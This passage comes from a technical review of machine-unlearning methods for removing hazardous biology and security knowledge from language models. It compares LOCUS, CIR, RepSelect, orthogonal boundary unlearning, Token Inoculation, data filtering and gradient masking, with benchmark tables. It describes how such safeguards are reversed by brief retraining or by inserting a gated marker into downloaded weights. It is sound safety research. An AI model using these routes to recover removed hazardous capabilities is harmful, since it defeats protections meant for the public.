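LOCUS removed the most and did the least harm, so its advantage can't come from weaker forgetting. Gradient ascent cost 10.6 points on MMLU, while LOCUS cost 2.5. About 8 of those 10.6 points were therefore avoidable, which means that they came from the method and not from structure that any removal would have to damage. (The individual scores are more reliable than the paper's summary of them. It puts gradient ascent's overall retention at 87.4 per cent, although the model kept less than 86 per cent of its accuracy on every multiple-choice test and its perplexity rose by 76 per cent.)

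Incomplete removal doesn't explain why LOCUS did less damage to other skills than gradient ascent. Both methods left much of the target in place, but gradient ascent seems to have left more. After 100 steps of retraining on held-out questions, the LOCUS model's accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 37.8 to 58.4 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent originally. The gradient ascent model's accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent.

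### Removing the common part of an update

LOCUS needs a harmless partner for each hazardous question. A simpler approach is to find what the forget texts have in common and leave it unchanged. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with a harmless fact. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact or by forgetting what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, they estimated that unlearning the Paris fact would also unlearn Madrid as Spain's capital 84 per cent as strongly. They based this estimate on a comparison of weight updates, not on measured losses in accuracy.

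The spillover follows from how training changes a weight matrix. For a single token, the update is the product of the incoming activation a and the gradient at the matrix's output. When another text produces the activation b, the update shifts the matrix's output for that text in proportion to the dot product a·b.

Suppose hazardous text has the activation (10, 1), where the first number is common to all biology text and the second is specific to one hazardous fact. Harmless biology text has the activation (10, 0). An ordinary update, computed from (10, 1), shifts the hazardous text by 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 units and the harmless text by 100, or 99 per cent as far. If we delete the common part first, the update is computed from (0, 1) and shifts the hazardous text by 1 unit and the harmless text by none. The experimenter can compensate for the weaker effect by taking larger steps.

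CIR finds the common part automatically. It computes the average activation over the forget texts and the 24 main directions in which their activations vary, then removes all of these from each activation. It does the same to the gradients, using 36 directions. This assumes that whatever many of the texts share is irrelevant to the hazard, which seems reasonable for isolated facts. But CIR might leave intact a general hazardous skill that most of the forget texts depend on.

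Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, stopping when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. No other method lowered hazardous accuracy by more than about one point within that limit, so they allowed the other methods a 3 per cent rise. They then retrained each model on other hazardous facts. CIR's remaining reduction in hazardous biology accuracy was 80 times as large as that of the next best method. The ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the next best method's reduction can't have been much more than one point. Still, CIR clearly made the model forget more while doing less harm to its performance on ordinary text.

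They also ran 50 unlearning experiments while tracking the loss on ordinary text from the same field. Later retraining on different hazardous facts did not reverse forgetting that occurred before this loss had risen by 0.1 per cent, but it usually reversed forgetting that occurred afterwards. The later forgetting probably came from breaking something common to the whole field, which training on any text from the field could repair.

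*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) weakens the common directions instead of deleting them. It adds up the weight gradients over the forget set, finds the 512 strongest directions, and shrinks each one in proportion to its strength. The weakest of the 512 stays the same, and a direction 100 times as strong keeps 1 per cent of its size. *RepSelect* does this on both the input and output sides of each MLP matrix, then makes a single update.

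In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions for hazardous biology text, about 1 per cent of the total, carried 36.4 per cent of the variation in the activations of ordinary biology text. Within the directions analysed, other unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent of their weight change into those 50, while RepSelect put in about 6 per cent. RepSelect should therefore do less damage to ordinary biology knowledge.

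The RepSelect experiment compared forgetting under a fixed limit on harm, whereas LOCUS did less harm for about the same forgetting. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a set amount. The researchers then retrained the models on other examples of the unwanted material. After this retraining, RepSelect still lowered the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did, in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original. The rivals had therefore done most of the harm they were allowed without removing much of the target.

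### Protecting the nearest harmless questions

CIR and RepSelect use what is common as a guide to what is useful. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) instead uses 2,076 harmless questions, each paired with a similar hazardous one, to choose what to protect.

The method runs the harmless questions through the model and records the inputs to the attention blocks' output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. It then finds the smallest set of main directions that contains 95 per cent of the inputs' total squared length. In a test with 100 questions, these directions took up an average of 8 per cent of the available dimensions, which leaves most of them available for unlearning.

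Any change to one of these matrices, ΔW, then acts only on the unprotected part of the input, h:

new output = Wh + ΔW(h − the part of h along the protected directions).

If the first axis is protected and the input is (3, 1), the change ΔW acts only on (0, 1). An input of (3, 0) produces exactly the same output as before. Ronchetti tried training ΔW by gradient ascent on hazardous security text and calculating it directly from the main directions of that text.

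The guarantee applies to only one matrix at a time, leaves out the remaining 5 per cent, and covers subjects other than security only where they use the same directions. The table shows results for the trained version. The last column gives the share of harmless partner questions that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Hazardous computer security | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
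|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 99.6% → 99.8% |

The first two models kept nearly all their hazardous knowledge, although Qwen answered only 3.9 per cent of hazardous requests, down from 22.5 per cent. Granite lost most of its hazardous knowledge, but it also lost nearly as much of its general knowledge. After allowing for guessing, its hazardous score fell by 77 per cent and its MMLU score by 73 per cent. In every configuration that lowered the hazardous score substantially, MMLU fell as well.

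The last column counts wrong answers the same as right ones, so it can't show that defensive skills survived. Granite answered 99.8 per cent of the harmless questions even after losing most of its general knowledge. In a separate test on Qwen, an unlearned model without protected directions also showed no decline on this measure.

### How near were the tests?

The results for LOCUS, CIR and RepSelect are good evidence that much of the damage to distant abilities came from the crudeness of earlier methods. Each new method lowered the upper limit on the least damage that removal can cause. But none of the three experiments reports a separate score for virology, medicine or defensive security. They mainly used Wikipedia text and broad exams, which could miss a serious loss in one small subject. LOCUS lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points, and a drop of that size could include 25-point falls in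 eight subjects the size of virology.

Lee and colleagues provide a closer test, although it doesn't include any of the newer selective methods. Virology is a suitable neighbour because, in a two-dimensional projection of a model's activations, 43 per cent of the virology questions fell inside the region containing 90 per cent of the hazardous biology questions. They removed the answer options and had another language model grade Qwen2.5-14B's written answers.

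| Method | Hazardous biology correct | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

NPO and refusal training lowered the hazardous score by about the same amount, but the model kept four times as much virology, a subject close to the hazardous material, under refusal training. Most of NPO's damage to virology was therefore avoidable if the goal is only to stop hazardous answers. But refusal training doesn't erase the hazardous knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how much virology would survive a precise erasure. To find out, someone would have to run LOCUS or RepSelect until the hazardous score fell to the same level, and report virology and college biology separately.

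There is even less evidence for computer security. Lee and colleagues think that harmless security knowledge is closer to hazardous security knowledge than harmless biology is to hazardous biology. When they applied their method to security, they added about 3,000 harmless security questions to the training data to keep the model from refusing too often.

### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it

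The Token Inoculation method leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model but makes access to it depend on a special marker. The researchers first score each sentence in a collection of biology papers by whether its wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. They insert the marker before the 40.5 per cent of sentences that score closest to laboratory manipulation, and continue training the model on the papers. They then fine-tune it to give real answers to hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The company running the model never inserts the marker for ordinary users, so they get the refusal.

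On the test without answer options, the Token Inoculation model answered 5.3 per cent of the hazardous questions and 29.5 per cent of the virology questions correctly. Both figures are better than RMU's, but the virology advantage is only eight questions out of 166 in a single run. The wrong answers also differed. At least one of three other language models found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of the RMU model's responses to hazardous questions, compared with 6.9 per cent of the Token Inoculation model's.

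The marker makes it possible to distinguish lost knowledge from withheld knowledge, as these multiple-choice scores show.

| Subject | Original model | Marker absent | Marker supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 79.2% | 10.1% | 80.4% |
| General biology | 89.6% | 66.4% | 84.9% |
| Virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | 53.6% |
| Non-science subjects | 79.4% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Without the marker, the model lost 23 points on general biology, mostly because it refused a fifth of the questions. Supplying the marker restored more than 18 points. Most of the loss shows how far the refusals spread, but in a damage matrix it would all look like structure shared between hazardous and general biology.

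Hazardous knowledge may help a model to refuse more precisely. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30 to 100 per cent. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.54). The researchers infer that the model bases its refusal on the answer it would otherwise give. Training on wrong answers could also have made the models less precise in some other way. But if the inference is right, erasing hazardous knowledge could make it harder for a model to learn which questions to refuse.

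Token Inoculation works only while the provider controls the marker. Typing the marker into a question doesn't help a user, because it has to appear at the start of the model's answer. In the main model, typing it slightly increased refusals. But anyone with a copy of the weights could insert it there and recover the full hazardous score, so the method doesn't protect a model that people can download.

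## Would some overlap remain however good the method?

Better methods have reduced collateral damage, but they can't remove any overlap that is inherent to two skills, meaning that any network with both skills will have it. Overlap may also be accidental, in which case another network could have learned both skills equally well without it. In the experiment with weights reserved for biology, models trained on identical texts differed about fourfold in collateral damage, which suggests that a good deal of overlap is accidental. It is much harder to show that any overlap is inherent.

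### Both kinds of overlap in one toy task

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task in which some skills build on others and some are unrelated. The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches, and each switch stands for its own group of the remaining digits. If one switch is on, the network has to decide whether its group contains an odd or an even number of ones. If several are on, it has to do this for their groups combined.

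A network that can already tell whether each group of bits has an odd or even number of 1s can easily do the same for the groups combined. For example, 1011 has an odd number of 1s and 1100 has an even number, so together they must have an odd number, and the network doesn't need to count the 1s again.

In one experiment, the combined question covered four groups of four digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on both the simple questions and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined question did. The successful networks probably learned the four simple answers first and then combined them, which is much easier than learning a rule for 16 digits directly. A network could answer the combined question without working out the four simple answers, but training is unlikely to find such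 a solution.

Another experiment used two combined skills, X and Y, with no digits in common, so the task didn't require a network to mix them. The researchers removed as many of the neurons least important to X as they could while still being able to restore X with brief retraining. In many networks, some of Y could still be recovered, but in others the procedure eliminated Y completely. This overlap was accidental, because the task was the same each time and the result depended on the network's random starting point.

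The overlap was also reversible. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on X for another 10,000 steps with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's weights, which pushes the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then prune more neurons without losing X, and could not recover Y at any level of pruning.

The results for a language model are less clear. When the team cut Llama-3.2-1B down to a model for Python code and then retrained it, removing random neurons worked about as well as removing the neurons that seemed to matter least to Python. Python may be spread across most of the network, or the retraining may have rebuilt whatever was lost. The team used a simple pruning method and didn't test the model's other skills, so this doesn't show that Python is inseparable from them.

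### The composition argument

The main reason to expect inherent overlap in dangerous skills is that a model might assemble them from harmless parts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar point about "latent information", meaning dangerous results that someone could piece together from innocuous training data. The argument needs four premises:

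1. The harmful skill consists of parts that a model can learn separately.
2. Legitimate skills need those parts too.
3. A model that has the parts can put them together, perhaps with a user's help.
4. Removal succeeds only if the model can no longer perform the harmful skill by any route.

A successful removal must therefore damage some legitimate skills, but the developer doesn't necessarily have to remove every part. Suppose the harmful skill needs either parts a and b or parts a and c. Removing a blocks both routes, and so does removing b and c together. The unavoidable damage is the damage done by removing the least harmful set of parts that blocks every route.

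A more capable model is more likely to be able to rebuild a removed skill from its parts. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a model that has never seen it can work out each step with a probability of 0.8. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 0.95 per step, the chance is about 60 per cent. A removal that is good enough for one model could therefore fail for a stronger one. Barez and colleagues don't report an experiment in which a model rebuilt a removed skill this way, so their argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

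The fourth premise is a choice about what to count as removal. In the toy task, the simple skills don't depend on the combined skill built from them, so an experimenter could in principle delete only the final combining step and leave them intact. Even inherent overlap therefore causes damage only if the developer also requires that the model be unable to rebuild the combined skill. That requirement is reasonable, since the 27 successes against none suggest that a network with the parts can learn the combined skill far more easily than one without them.

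How well the argument works depends on what the developer wants to remove:

- **A fact.** Nobody can deduce a professor's office number from other knowledge, so the first premise fails. Any overlap between this fact and others should be accidental.
- **A procedure.** A laboratory protocol may consist of textbook steps plus a few details that people found by trial and error. A developer can remove the details and keep the steps. The remaining danger is that the model works out the details for itself, or that a user supplies them. Barez and colleagues give the similar example of a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts.
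- **A general reasoning skill.** Someone defending a computer system and someone attacking it both need to find mistakes in software. They differ in what they do with the mistakes, so there is no separate harmful part to remove.

### A model that never saw the data

The natural yardstick for a removal is a model trained from the start without the target data. If this model also lacks some ability, no method could have kept that ability just by removing the influence of the same data more carefully. The loss on any neighbouring subject then has two parts:

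total loss = (original score − retrained score) + (retrained score − unlearned score).

The first part comes from the missing data. The second comes from the unlearning method, and a better method could avoid it.

The yardstick also determines what should happen when the forget set and the retain set share information. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained only on the retain set, so shared knowledge must survive. If a newspaper asks a developer to remove its report of an earthquake, the model should lose the report's wording and anything that only the report contained. It should still be able to give the earthquake's magnitude if an encyclopedia in the retain set also states it.

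To test this, Jeung and colleagues invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. They trained one copy of a Llama 3 model on all five documents and another on all but the fifth. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the first copy to remove the fifth document. The table gives the results for five of these methods. The scores measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches the correct answers, with 100 as the maximum.

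| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight changes from training on the document) | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
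| Task vector after selective gradient ascent | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

RMU lowered the score on shared facts by 24.6 points. The retrained model lost 0.3 points, so the other 24.3 were avoidable. RMU lowered the score on facts found only in the other documents by 24.7 points. The retrained model lost 3.9 points on those facts, so 20.8 were avoidable.

None of the nine methods came close to the retrained model. They scored between 24 and 55 on facts they should have removed and between 34 and 74 on shared facts they should have kept. Some damage was guaranteed, because the researchers ran each method until the score on the other documents' facts fell below 70, but even then the methods had not removed the target facts. These are arbitrary facts about invented people, which ought to be the easiest to separate, so the failure must lie mostly with the methods.

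A model retrained only on the retained text is a less suitable yardstick for dangerous capabilities. If a hazardous fact also appears in one retained textbook, this definition of unlearning requires the model to keep it. The retrained model may also be able to assemble a harmful skill from the retained text. An unlearned model that matched it would then count as perfectly unlearned but still be dangerous.

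### What filtered models lose

Retraining a large model for every removal would be too expensive, but a few groups have trained models from scratch on filtered data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9 per cent of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept many of them. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

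The table shows accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the separate-answer test, the researchers give the model one option at a time and check which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives about 25 per cent on both tests.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, separate answers | MMLU | Average of MMLU and three other general tests |
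|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weaker | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the separate-answer scores down to about the level of guessing while hardly affecting the general tests. The strong filter cost 1.7 points on MMLU and the weaker one cost 0.1, so the harmless documents that the strong filter discarded may account for most of its cost. (With one model for each filter, a difference this small could also be chance.)

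On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept about half of their advantage over guessing. They may have learned from documents that the filter missed, worked out answers from ordinary biology, or learned tricks for choosing between options. Only working out answers from ordinary biology would support the composition argument, and the scores don't show which of these happened.

There is little evidence about the subjects where inherent overlap should be greatest. O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU into a set without biology and a set with high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap so much with the hazardous questions. This makes sense for testing unrelated and clearly harmless knowledge, but it leaves out the subjects that would be hardest to preserve in a careful removal.

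Shilov and colleagues did measure the loss on neighbouring subjects, in much smaller models trained on Wikipedia. They compared filtering with selective gradient masking, which steers biology into reserved weights. They deleted those weights after training. Their weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

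They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 7 per cent means that ordinary training on all the articles would have reached the same loss with 7 per cent less computation. A negative penalty means that the model did better than ordinary training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
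| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter gives the best estimate of the unavoidable loss, because it removed no articles labelled as neighbouring subjects. The researchers attribute the 7 per cent loss in those subjects to the removal of biology articles that also help a model learn them. The true effect is probably larger, because the filtered models used the freed computation to train on the remaining articles, which improved general subjects by 10 per cent. If the neighbouring subjects gained as much, the loss from the missing biology must have been about 15 per cent (1 − 0.93 ÷ 1.10).

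The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one, but did far more damage to the neighbouring subjects. Masking removed the most biology, and damaged those subjects more than the weak filter but less than the strict one. Ordinary training would have needed 5 per cent of its computation to match the weakly filtered model on biology, but only 1 per cent to match the masked one. Some of the extra damage from masking, compared with the weak filter, may therefore come from removing biology from articles about medicine and chemistry, but some must come from masking itself, which also slowed learning on general subjects.

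Even the weak filter's collateral damage isn't a firm lower limit, because it depends on how finely the developer selects the data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to other abilities. At least some of the collateral damage from filtering whole documents is therefore avoidable. Adding text about a neighbouring subject might also make up for what the missing documents would have taught.

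### Remove, separate or restrict?

Unlearning is the only one of these approaches that works on an existing model, but it is often easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology as well as one that had never lost it. This took 50 steps for a model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 each for the strictly filtered and masked models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about hazardous biology. Filtering therefore seems the better choice for isolated facts and the rare details of a procedure, if a developer can identify the dangerous text before training. It also adds little computation, since O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1 per cent of what they needed to train a model.

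Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including medical researchers. Masking could avoid this by producing two models from a single training run, a full one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues found that keeping biology knowledge in the full model conflicts with removing it from the reduced one. With their usual settings, the full model was poor at biology even before they deleted the reserved weights. Its compute penalty was 85 per cent. When they let biology articles change some of the shared weights and reserved more neurons for biology, the full model's penalty fell to 30 per cent. The penalty after deletion was 88 per cent, which means the removal was less thorough than with filtering.

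This conflict could arise because biology needs machinery that other subjects also use. But the full model may also have had too little room, since the usual settings reserved only 64 neurons per layer for biology, compared with 256 in the relaxed version. Reserving 256 neurons per layer while keeping the strict masking would help separate the two explanations.

Neither approach helps much when a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. The researchers note that a provider could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

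For general reasoning skills, restricting who may use the model is the only option that preserves legitimate uses. Barez and colleagues also warn that removing a detailed understanding of security flaws could make some models less safe by leaving them unable to recognise and avoid those flaws.

Restrictions, like the marker in Token Inoculation, fail once people can download the model. People can also retrain it or give it the missing text. Removing facts and details still makes misuse harder, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good enough text for retraining would be a major obstacle. The WMDP exams and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to put together. But if the danger lies in a general skill, the developer must either publish the model with that skill or withhold it.
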